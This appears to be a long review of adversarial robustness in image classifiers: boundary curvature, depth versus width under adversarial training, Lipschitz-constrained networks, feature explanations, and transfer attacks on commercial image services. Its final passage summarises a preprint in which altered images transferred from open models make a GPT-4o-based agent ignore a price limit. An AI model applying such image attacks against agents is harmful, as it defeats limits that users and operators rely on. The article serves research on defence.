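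The paper also disputes earlier curvature formulas. It tests them on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius. On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, a formula from work on random networks had an average error of 0.1, which is exactly what would result if the formula gave all nine curvatures correctly and added a zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's later thesis had an average error of about 150, apparently because it does not scale the gradient to length 1. The 2017 paper on class regions prints the same unscaled formula, so its exact curvature values are reliable only if its code included the scaling.

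Training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy. The two standard networks had similar distances. Among the adversarially trained networks, WideResNet's boundary was farther away, but this difference was much smaller than the one between standard and adversarial training. The curvature results for WideResNet are based on only ten images and eight directions. The MNIST results were mostly similar and varied little across five training runs.

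It is less clear how much of this applies to VGG. Both architectures are very deep and have shortcuts around their layers, so comparing them does not show what happens when a plain stack grows from 11 to 19 layers. The networks in the curvature measurements also used ELU instead of VGG's ReLU, and CIFAR-10 images have about a fiftieth as many input values as VGG's usual images. Training probably has a large effect in VGG too, but the finding that architecture has little effect may not hold.

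### Flat and curved boundaries as causes of fragility

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to nearly linear behaviour, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed universal perturbations to large curvature. These explanations concern different properties, so they do not necessarily conflict. The distance to the nearest boundary point determines the smallest change that fools a network on one image, whether the boundary is flat or curved. Curvature affects how many other directions lead across the boundary and whether the same direction works for many images.

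The 50 directions that Paiton and colleagues found suggest that the decision boundary bends, even though it is close to flat in most directions. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine flat boundaries around any image. If their search worked perfectly on such a classifier and met no pixel limits, each step would take the shortest remaining route to one of these boundaries. Every later direction would be perpendicular to that route, so it would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. The search would therefore end after at most nine directions.

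In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues attributed adversarial vulnerability to classifiers not being flexible enough. Their explanation concerns where the boundary lies. Their brightness classifier is fragile because its flat boundary lies close to every image. A flat boundary farther from the images would be robust, and adversarial training produces boundaries that are both flatter and farther away. This does not prove that flattening causes the extra distance. Experiments that penalise curvature during training can test that more directly.

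Depth could still matter if it increased curvature. In some random networks, the largest principal curvatures grow exponentially with the number of layers. If trained VGG networks behaved the same way, and the extra curvature were positive and shared between images, VGG-19 should be easier to fool with a universal perturbation than VGG-16. In the 2016 measurements, VGG-19 was slightly harder to fool under both budgets.

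## Training networks of different depth to be robust

Standard training does not explicitly optimize for distance between the decision boundary and the images, so extra layers may not have been useful in the comparisons so far. Adversarial training is harder because the network has to classify a whole region around each training image correctly. If shallow networks cannot do this, depth could improve robustness under adversarial training, even though VGG-16 and VGG-19 are about equally robust after standard training.

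### From 152 to 638 layers

In 2017, Madry and colleagues trained networks only on images attacked with PGD and found that widening a network made it substantially more robust. Xie and Yuille tested depth on ImageNet in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019). They started from ResNet-152 and added residual blocks, which are small groups of layers with a shortcut around them, until the network had 638 layers. During training, a 30-step PGD attack pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class and could change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255. They tested the networks with the same kind of attack, run for 2,000 steps.

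The last column of the table divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. It approximates the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attacked ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% | 68.0% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% | 69.0% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% | 68.2% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% | 69.3% |
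| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% | 69.5% |

In Xie and Yuille's experiments, adversarially trained networks became more accurate under attack with each increase in depth, gaining 4.5 points in total. With standard training, going from 152 to 338 layers added only 0.5 points of accuracy on clean images, and the gains became marginal beyond ResNet-200. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks usually called deep are still shallow for adversarial training.

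However, clean accuracy rose slightly more than accuracy under attack, so the ratio between them hardly changed. The paper's text gives ResNet-638 a clean accuracy of 68.7% instead of 67.2%, and with that figure the ratio does not rise at all. Depth seems to have helped mainly by increasing the number of clean images the networks recognised, rather than by making recognised images harder to attack. That is still a benefit, since adversarial training had lowered ResNet-152's clean accuracy by about 17 points.

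In the same experiments, the choice of training images affected robustness much more than depth did. Training ResNet-152 on both clean and attacked images, rather than attacked images alone, lowered its accuracy under attack from 39.2% to 20.9%. Halving the batch size from 4,096 to 2,048 images raised that accuracy by 1.1 points, compared with 1.6 points for the 48 extra layers of ResNet-200.

Xie and Yuille traced this loss to batch normalisation. Clean and attacked images produce different means and variances inside the network, and a single set of statistics fits neither. When they kept separate statistics for the two kinds of image, training on both reached 38.3%. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, gave 39.0%.

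Against 10 steps of PGD, the network trained on both clean and attacked images scored 56.2%, and the one trained only on attacked images scored 52.5%. After 2,000 steps their order was reversed, so testing with only the short attack would have made the wrong network look more robust.

### Trade-off curves for VGG-5, VGG-16 and VGG-19

ResNets have shortcuts, so these results may not apply to networks without them, such as VGG. *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) varied the depth of VGG on CIFAR-10, using VGG-16, VGG-19 and a VGG-5 made from the first four convolutional layers of VGG-16 and one fully connected layer.

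A single adversarially trained network shows only one compromise between clean and robust accuracy, so they traced a curve for each architecture. Every point on the curve comes from a network trained to minimise

ξ · (loss on attacked images) + (1 − ξ) · (loss on clean images).

Training is almost standard when ξ is near 0 and almost purely adversarial when ξ is near 1. The networks were trained at five values of ξ, from 0.001 to 0.999, mostly with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3.

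Greater depth or width raised accuracy on both clean and attacked images. But as training shifted towards clean images, accuracy on attacked images fell more in larger networks, so extra layers add little robustness when a network is trained only for clean accuracy.

VGG-16's best accuracy under attack almost matched ResNet-50's, although the two differ greatly in capacity. Deng and colleagues took this as support for Su and colleagues' view that the type of network matters more than its size. This support is weak, because two different types with nearly equal robustness do not show that type matters. The result does suggest that a plain 16-layer stack can compete with a 50-layer network with shortcuts, at least at this budget.

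The comparison is stronger evidence about shallow networks than about the choice between VGG-16 and VGG-19. VGG-5 lacks three of VGG's five convolutional blocks, and each unit in its last convolutional layer covers a patch of only 14×14 pixels, whereas VGG-16 and VGG-19 have the same number of blocks and the same pooling. The ℓ2 budget was also smaller than the 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, and extra capacity may help less when the budget is small.

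### Depth at the start and at the end

All these experiments varied only the total depth of the network. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) separately varied the depth of each stage of a WideResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer. The network, WRN-34-10, has 34 layers and a channel multiplier of 10. It has three stages, each with five blocks of two convolutional layers, and each new stage works at a lower resolution.

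The experiment covered 125 networks, with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each of three stages. All were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Under 20-step PGD, some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about 6 points depending on how the blocks were divided among the stages.

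The five most robust networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages, while the standard network, with five in each, ranked 45th. The best of 125 results on one test set will be partly luck, but a controlled comparison gave a similar result. When Huang and colleagues changed one stage and kept five blocks in each of the others, removing blocks from either of the first two stages reduced robustness, and removing them from the last stage increased it.

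Narrowing the last stage had a similar effect. Cutting its width multiplier from 10 to 4 gave about the same robust accuracy as the best depth setting, roughly 54%, with 17 million parameters instead of 22 million. But removing the last stage altogether left the network about 2 points less robust than the standard one.

Huang and colleagues then scaled all three widths of this slimmer network together. Between the smallest and largest versions, parameters rose from 1.07 to 68.12 million, clean accuracy from 80.6% to 88.1%, and accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 55.4%. Accuracy under PGD stayed at about 63% of clean accuracy. As in Xie and Yuille's experiment, added capacity helped the network classify more images correctly but did not make the ones it classified correctly much harder to attack.

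### The Lipschitz explanation

Huang and colleagues explained their results as a balance between capacity and the Lipschitz constant. Adversarial training needs capacity, but a deeper or wider network can stretch a change more. For fully connected networks with random Gaussian weights, they proved that the expected Lipschitz constant is at most

∏ⱼ (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ,

where hⱼ is the width of layer j and σⱼ is the standard deviation of its weights.

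This limit grows exponentially with depth, but it depends on width only because σ is held fixed. Under He initialisation, σ is √(2/h), so with equal widths each factor is 2√h · √(2/h) = 2√2, regardless of width. Sixteen layers give a limit of about 17 million, which is loose, as bounds that multiply one factor per layer usually are. The formula also does not apply directly to trained weights.

Huang and colleagues' measurements are more informative. For each test image, they attacked the network and divided the change in its output by the change in the input. This ratio rose from block to block within a stage and fell at the start of the next. Narrowing the last stage lowered the ratio for the whole network, whereas narrowing the first stage lowered it only in that stage's blocks. Narrowing the last stage also increased the number of images whose label the attack could not change. This second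 result matters because a smaller ratio could merely reflect smaller scores.

Extending the width rule to VGG-11 by narrowing its late layers cut its parameters from 9.23 to 5.83 million. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 39.84% to 40.65%, and accuracy under the four other attacks tested also improved, while clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Because the change removed channels from the late layers rather than whole layers, the result gives only indirect evidence about VGG's depth.

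The gain is also small compared with other effects. Both figures come from the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) that was most robust to PGD. By the end of training, the original VGG-11's robust accuracy had fallen to 37.21%. This late decline is called robust overfitting: the network keeps fitting attacked training images while becoming less robust on new ones. DenseNet-121 reached 50.34% with fewer parameters than the original VGG-11, so the choice of architecture mattered far more than trimming the last layers.

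### Why both findings can be right

Xie and Yuille found that deeper networks are more robust, and Huang and colleagues found that the last stage should be shallower. These findings are compatible because a network can have a shallower last stage and still be deeper overall. The best network in the grid has 9 + 7 + 1 = 17 blocks and 38 layers, while the standard network has 15 blocks and 34 layers. The best network has about half as many parameters as the standard one because a block in the last stage has roughly 16 times as many weights as one in the first.

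Standard ResNets also add most of their depth before the last stage. ResNet-152 has 3, 8, 36 and 3 blocks in its four stages, and ResNet-200 has 3, 24, 36 and 3. If Xie and Yuille used these layouts, they added every new block to the second stage when going from 152 to 200 layers. They do not specify where the blocks went in the 338-, 518- and 638-layer networks.

ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-S, two more recent convolutional networks for ImageNet, allow a similar comparison. They have the same widths and differ only in the third of their four stages, which has 9 blocks in ConvNeXt-T and 27 in ConvNeXt-S. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists results for adversarially trained versions of both from the same research group. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, the shallower network scored 50.1% and the deeper one 53.6%. Clean accuracy rose by only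 1.6 points, so depth may also have made recognised images harder to attack here. The test used 1,000 images and one trained network of each kind.

The datasets may explain the rest of the difference. ImageNet has larger images and a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so a last stage that is too large for CIFAR-10 could be about right for ImageNet. In their retraining experiments, Siddiqui and Breuel also found that later layers mattered more for larger images.

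This suggests that, under adversarial training, VGG would benefit more from extra layers in its early blocks than in its late ones, where VGG-16 and VGG-19 add them. Yet after standard training, VGG-13 was less robust than VGG-11 despite its extra early layers. Perhaps early layers strengthen whatever features the network learns, which are fragile under standard training and robust under adversarial training. Testing this would require training VGG networks with each method while moving the same number of layers from early blocks to late ones.

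### Data, compute and current records

Depth explains little of the progress in robust accuracy since 2017. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, rose from 44% for Madry and colleagues' network to 71% in 2023. It also reports that more compute improves adversarial training less than standard training, and that some of the leading results are hard to reproduce exactly.

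Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on model size and data. They trained WideResNets with 28 to 82 layers and 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images of its own. They then fitted the formula

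loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. B and E also depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones. A/N^α is the loss that a larger network could remove and B/D^β the loss that more data could remove. E remains however large both become.

Bartoldson and colleagues report that their scaling laws accurately predict the robustness of untested combinations, even though the formula has no term for depth. This suggests that depth matters mostly through the parameters it adds. The test is not strict, because the deeper networks in their set were mostly also the larger ones.

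With good artificial images, the best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.56 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.43. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be about 3.6 times as large and the dataset about 2.7 times as large. With poor images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, so more of the compute should go into the network.

Their largest model, WRN-94-16, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack after training on 300 million different artificial images. Their smaller WRN-82-8 has more layers than the earlier record holder, WRN-70-16, but half its width and about a third of its parameters. It scored about 1 point higher with the same training compute. Depth was a better use of parameters than width in this comparison, although the training setup also changed.

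The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. People scored about the same in a small test on the attacked images, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fit. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching this level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times the compute used to set their record.

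Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the current leaders on RobustBench. All of them use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network's features after training.

| Test | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WRN-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
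| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Swin-L is a transformer, which combines information from different parts of the image by computing how relevant they are to each other. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these records have stood for about two years. Robust models are still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel found that the ImageNet models on the leaderboard were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these images than standard versions of the same architectures.

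Training can change robustness a great deal even when depth is fixed. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists two versions of Swin-B, a smaller relative of Swin-L, from different groups. Both have 87.8 million parameters, but they scored 38.8% and 53.1% under AutoAttack. The 14.3-point gap is about four times the difference between the two ConvNeXt networks.

Extra data had a similarly large effect in Huang and colleagues' experiments. A WRN-34-12's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.18% to 60.96% when they added 500,000 training images and used a training method designed for the extra data. Redistributing the network's width between stages, while keeping its size nearly the same, added less than a percentage point.

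Width can also raise robustness without extra depth. The same ImageNet list includes three sizes of the XCiT transformer, each with 12 main blocks. As their parameters increased from 26.3 to 46.4 to 103.8 million, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 47.0% to 49.6%. A different transformer with only 22.8 million parameters scored 49.5%, so size is a poor predictor of robustness across architectures and training recipes.

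*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a stronger benefit from size, with the success rate of attacks falling by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, largely regardless of how the models were trained. But this rate is an average over random noise, masks, inserted objects and corrupted or restyled images. None of these attacks searches for the worst change to a given image, so the trend probably reflects resistance to ordinary disturbances more than input margins.

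### Training for larger margins

Adversarial training enlarges the input margin indirectly, by penalising errors within a fixed distance. A linear model shows what this does to the weights. Suppose a model predicts a number y from an input x as θ·x, and an attacker may change each coordinate of x by up to ε. The attacker moves each coordinate in whichever direction increases the error, so the worst squared error is

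(|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖₁)²,

where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With weights of 3 and 4 and ε = 0.1, the attack adds 0.7 to the error. Training against the attack therefore favours small weights, which make the function less steep. Deng and colleagues proved that, when a linear model can fit the data exactly, this training is equivalent to the lasso, a standard statistical method that limits the sum of absolute weights.

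A deep network has no such simple formula for the margin, so some methods train on an estimate of it. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) used the score gap divided by the length of its gradient, which is the same estimate that treats the decision boundary as flat. Their loss penalises any image whose estimated distance is below a target. In the earlier example of a circular boundary, the estimate was 2.7 and the true distance was 2, so with a target of 2.5 the loss would not penalise that image, even though its true distance is below the target.

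They also applied the penalty to the outputs of hidden layers. How well a margin there protects the image depends on how much the preceding layers can amplify a change to the input. If those layers can amplify a change by a factor of 10, a hidden margin of 1 guarantees an input margin of only 0.1. In a deeper network, more layers come before the last hidden ones, so a margin near the end may guarantee a smaller margin at the input.

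Ding and colleagues (2020) worked directly with the input margin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary. For each correctly classified image, their method searches for the smallest change that fools the network, then trains on the changed image, which pushes the boundary away from the original. Each image gets its own budget, whereas a fixed budget requires the same distance for every image, even one close to a genuine example of another class.

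The search for the shortest change is a form of attack. If it misses the shortest change, it overestimates the margin and training stops too early. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a comparison of margin-based methods, warns that training on images from one attack can also produce a network that resists only that kind of attack.

### Training for smoothness

Adversarially trained networks have flatter decision boundaries, which raises the question of whether flattening alone would make a network robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a penalty on the curvature of the loss:

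‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ is the loss, z is a direction in which it tends to curve strongly, and h is a small step. The penalty is zero if the gradient stays the same along the step. They reported robustness about on par with adversarial training.

Low curvature helps because it limits how quickly the loss can increase. If the gradient has length g and the curvature is at most c, changing the input by a distance ε raises the loss by at most about gε + ½cε². With g = 1, ε = 0.5 and c = 20, the limit is 3, and curvature contributes 2.5 of that. Lowering c to 2 reduces the limit to 0.75. A function with low curvature but a steep gradient is still fragile, so the method also needs training to keep the gradient small relative to the score margin.

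This is evidence that smoothness can cause robustness. But the penalty applies to the loss, which can become less curved when all the scores shrink, even if the decision boundary stays the same. The classification loss discourages this shrinking because it is lower when the correct class has a large score.

A smooth activation function removes the jumps in the gradient that occur when a ReLU unit switches on or off. SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the input, and its slope is ½ at zero and changes gradually on both sides. Smoother gradients may help the attack used during training find images that are harder for the network to classify, and so give it better examples to learn from. All of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks use SiLU, so their results do not show how much it contributes.

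### Training one layer at a time

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, control the hidden layers without adversarial images. Their method trains a layer, freezes it and moves on to the next. For each layer, it computes the ratio of the average squared distance between images of different classes to that between images of the same class. The layer's loss is

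|ratio − α| + β · (classification loss),

where α is a target slightly above 1 and β sets the weight of the classification loss. That loss comes from a temporary linear classifier with fixed random weights, which the researchers discard once the layer is trained. The aim is to make each class more compact and to separate the classes a little more at every layer.

One study trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST and on small greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 images. Classifiers that took the later hidden layers as input were more accurate than those that took the first, and they lost accuracy more slowly as FGSM attacks or random noise became stronger. Networks trained with the study's method also resisted both better than a network trained in the usual way.

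This comparison of depths is unusually clean because later layers don't affect earlier ones during training. Reading the class from the second layer is therefore the same as training a network with two hidden layers. The gain from each extra layer supports the argument from abstraction, provided training makes every layer separate the classes.

However, the attacks are too weak to show that the boundary moved away. Ren and colleagues used tanh, an activation function that levels off for large positive and negative inputs. The gradient then depends mostly on the few units that have not levelled off, and one step along its signs can miss an adversarial example that PGD would find. This problem could get worse with each layer and make the later layers look more robust than they are. Random noise is an even weaker test. PGD with many steps and restarts, or AutoAttack, would test the method better.

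### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A network can also be built so that every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which means that no layer enlarges a change in its input. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 too, whether it has 11 layers or 19. The guaranteed radius is at least the score margin divided by √2, so to guarantee an ℓ2 distance of 36/255, or about 0.14, the correct class's score has to exceed every other class's by 0.2.

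VGG's plain design suits this approach because its ReLU and max-pooling layers already have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Only the layers with weights need to be constrained. Dividing a layer's weights by its largest singular value, which power iteration can estimate, reduces its constant to 1.

Dividing by the largest singular value also shrinks the signal in every other direction, and this loss compounds with depth. If a useful difference between two classes lies in a direction that each layer multiplies by 0.8, 8.6% of the difference remains after 11 layers, 2.8% after 16, and 1.4% after 19. The score margins shrink with it, and the guarantee shrinks in proportion. Ordinary networks make up for such losses by amplifying the signal in some layers, which the constraint forbids.

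Orthogonal layers avoid this loss. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing lengths, so all its singular values are 1 and the difference between two images keeps its size. Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal than ordinary matrices because neighbouring positions of a filter share inputs.

ReLU still discards differences between negative values. For example, it maps both (−3, 2) and (−1, 2) to (0, 2), which reduces the distance between them from 2 to 0. Many constrained networks instead sort the values in each pair, which turns these inputs into (2, −3) and (2, −1) and keeps the distance at 2.

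Shortcuts make very deep ordinary networks trainable, but they can also amplify changes to the input. A block that outputs x + g(x) can double a change even if g has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so sixteen blocks could multiply it by 65,536. Averaging x and g(x) brings the block's constant back to 1, but it weakens the signal wherever the two point in different directions.

Even with these designs, the networks need a great deal of data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on CIFAR-10 and measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network is guaranteed to classify correctly under any change within a chosen distance. Each doubling of the dataset helped less than the one before, and the benefit of more data eventually faded unless the network grew too. With the dataset fixed, longer training also brought diminishing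 gains. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar pattern for adversarial training, though both findings concern network size rather than depth specifically.

The same paper cites a certified accuracy of 78.1% on CIFAR-10, which other researchers reached by adding a million artificial images. Results of this kind usually refer to an ℓ2 distance of 36/255, and no attack within the certified distance can lower the 78.1%. RobustBench's leader scores 87.28% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, about 3.5 times as large, but that figure is only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

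## Attacks carried from VGG to other models and deployed systems

Most of the attacks so far used the target network's gradients. An attacker who cannot read the target's weights can make adversarial images on another network, called a surrogate, and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also fool the target. When a change made on VGG-16 also fools a network with a different depth and design, the two networks share a direction in which small changes fool them. VGG shares many such weaknesses with other networks, as Su and colleagues found that its adversarial images transfer unusually well, and universal perturbations made on it also fool other networks.

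### Shared boundaries, different gradients

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) measured transfer among VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, using 100 ImageNet photographs that all five networks classified correctly. Adversarial images made on VGG-16 fooled the three ResNets 78% to 83% of the time and GoogLeNet 95% of the time. Images made on those four networks fooled VGG-16 79% to 81% of the time. VGG-16's images fooled ResNet-152 only 5 percentage points less often than they fooled ResNet-50, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 photographs.

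The changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 levels on the 0–255 scale. For VGG-16's input, with pixel values scaled to 0–1, this is an ℓ2 length of about 34, roughly 60 times the distance to the decision boundary that Fawzi and colleagues measured. Changes of less than 2 levels still fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly to others.

Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular. Such directions can still overlap enough for an attack to transfer, because a long change needs only a small component towards the second network's boundary. If that boundary is flat and lies 0.58 away, a change of length 34 crosses it when the cosine of the angle between the change and the shortest path is just 0.017. Random noise typically has a cosine of about 0.0026, so noise of the same length covers only about 15% of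 the distance.

For one photograph of an anemone fish, the researchers plotted the decision boundaries of all five models in a plane that contained VGG-16's gradient. The boundaries largely coincided, but VGG-16 had a small hole inside the region where it gave the correct label. An adversarial image in that hole would fool VGG-16 but none of the other models, so some of VGG-16's weaknesses may be unique to it.

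### Clarifai and other image services

Liu and colleagues then attacked Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its model, training data or list of labels. They judged that Clarifai labelled all 100 original photographs correctly. They submitted 200 altered images designed to cause any wrong label and 200 designed to produce a chosen one. They computed the changes for half of each set against VGG-16 alone, and for the other half against VGG-16, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 together.

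Most of the images designed to cause any wrong label succeeded, but the researchers gave exact success rates only for the images designed to cause a chosen label.

| Images made on | Clarifai's labels were unrelated to the true label | Clarifai's labels were close to the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Ensemble of four networks | 76% | 18% |

Clarifai labelled an altered image of a viaduct "window" and "wall" when the attack's target label was "window screen". The researchers had to judge such matches by eye because Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's. The ensemble images were also changed more, by about 31 levels compared with 24, which may account for part of the improvement.

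An attack that aims for a chosen label is harder to transfer because both networks must have the same class on the far side of the boundary. In the plane around the anemone fish image, the boundaries of the correct region matched, but the labels farther out differed between networks. No network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels in the plane.

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested four larger services with adversarial images made on ResNets. Averaged over nine attacks and several ways of training the surrogate, Google Cloud Vision failed to label 23% of the images correctly, Baidu 19%, AWS Rekognition 7% and Alibaba's Aliyun 6%. These averages include attacks that look for the smallest possible change, which transferred worst. Mao and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the services, because the results depend on the chosen classes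 and on how the researchers matched labels.

Unlike Su and colleagues, Mao and colleagues found no surrogate architecture that transferred best to the commercial services. The surrogate's depth made no measurable difference in object classification, where ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers gave rates within 0.2 points of one another. Mao and colleagues trained or fine-tuned their surrogates on about 5,000 photographs in ten classes, while Su and colleagues used networks trained on all of ImageNet, so VGG's advantage may depend on the surrogate's training. The targets also differed. A commercial service can differ from VGG in training data, size and design, so we cannot tell from its error rate which of these made the attack succeed or fail.

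### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks share weaknesses because they learn the same fragile patterns from the data. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Standard training rewards only usefulness, so a network may rely as much on a faint pattern that predicts "cat" as on the cat's ears.

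To test this, the researchers altered every CIFAR-10 training image so that a ResNet-50 assigned it to the next class in the list, then relabelled the image with that class. Cats were labelled "deer", for instance, although they still looked like cats. A new network trained only on these images classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, against 10% expected from guessing. The changes must have contained patterns that help a network recognise real deer, rather than merely exploiting meaningless faults in the ResNet-50. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, a network trained the same way reached 64.4%.

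Choosing the wrong labels at random gave higher accuracies, 63.3% and 87.9%, but this version is less convincing. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that faint traces of robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) pointed out in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that the next-class version controls for this, because robust features there would lead a model to the wrong answer.

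Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether shared fragile features explain transfer. They trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. VGG was well behind the others, learning the least from ResNet-50's fragile features and being the hardest to fool with its adversarial examples.

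The evidence from five architectures and one surrogate is limited, but an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran supports the link between transfer and useful features. He made adversarial examples that deliberately did not transfer, and new networks trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images. The result also shows that some adversarial examples do not rely on useful features, a point Engstrom and colleagues accept.

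Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) disputed how useful the fragile features are in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. The features helped networks trained on labelled images but were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. Li and colleagues therefore regard them as shortcuts specific to a type of training. Two classifiers trained on labels could still share these shortcuts, which could still explain why attacks transfer between VGG and ResNet.

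### VGG and style transfer

VGG's position in that experiment prompted Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, to propose a reason why style transfer works well with VGG but poorly with ResNet unless the programmer adds special techniques. Style transfer adjusts an image until its features in a trained network match the content of one picture and the style of another. Nakano suggested that VGG learns fewer fragile features, so matching its features produces changes that look right to people.

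Nakano replaced an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, and the style transfer images improved drastically, though they were slightly noisier than VGG-19's. He chose the best output of each network by eye. The experiment shows that adversarial training can improve style transfer, but it doesn't show that robustness is why VGG is good at it. Nakano noted that VGG's predictions are only slightly more robust than ResNet's, and that AlexNet's are more robust than either, even though AlexNet was not known to work well for style transfer.

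In their response, Ilyas and his co-authors reported that AlexNet does work if the style comes from its early layers. They then measured how far an attacker can move the output of a layer f:

R(f) = E[max ‖f(x′) − f(x₁)‖] / E[‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖]

Here x₁ and x₂ are different images, and x′ is the allowed change to x₁ that moves the layer's output furthest. A lower value means a more robust layer. The first few layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Later VGG layers were not robust, and style transfer failed when it used only those layers.

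This measurement counts against the argument that abstraction should make later layers harder to disturb. It also complicates Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that robustness has to begin in the early layers, because VGG-16 as a whole is fragile even though its early layers are fairly robust on this measure. However, the two studies used different data and training, and early layers can keep a change small while still passing on the part that later layers amplify.

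The later paper *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (2021) found that VGG transfers style more faithfully than ResNet even when both have random weights, so features learned in training cannot fully explain the difference. The paper attributes it to ResNet's shortcuts, which produce feature maps with low entropy, where a few strong responses dominate.

### Why images made on VGG transfer well

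The result from Ilyas and colleagues concerns attacks that target VGG, so it does not explain why images made on VGG fool other networks. *TREND* (2020) confirms that attacks transfer more from VGG to ResNet than from ResNet to VGG on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most networks may learn the fragile features VGG uses, while ResNets also learn others that VGG does not, but this is conjecture. One could test this directly by training several architectures on relabelled images made with VGG instead of ResNet-50.

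Su and colleagues' explanation, that VGG's simple convolutional design underlies the later networks, is also untested. Researchers have tested the effect of shortcuts only in networks that have them. In *Skip Connections Matter* (2020), giving more weight to gradients that pass through the shortcuts made images from ResNets and DenseNets transfer better to Inception V3. An attacker can therefore use shortcuts to improve transfer, but this cannot explain the success of images made on VGG, which has no shortcuts. Images from deeper networks in the same family also mostly transferred better, but those networks had more shortcuts too, so the experiment does not isolate depth.

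### Commercial vision-language models

Recent preprints show that adversarial images made on open models can still fool some commercial large vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. The open models used in these attacks are other vision-language models or their image encoders rather than VGG.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, an April 2026 preprint, tested altered images meant to make an AI agent ignore a price limit. Images made using one open model succeeded against GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the model. Images made using both models succeeded 41% of the time, and adding two more models raised this to 45%. The preprint describes these figures as rounded and descriptive. The target stayed the same, so the threefold increase came entirely from the attack. A transfer rate therefore depends on the attack as well as the target's robustness.

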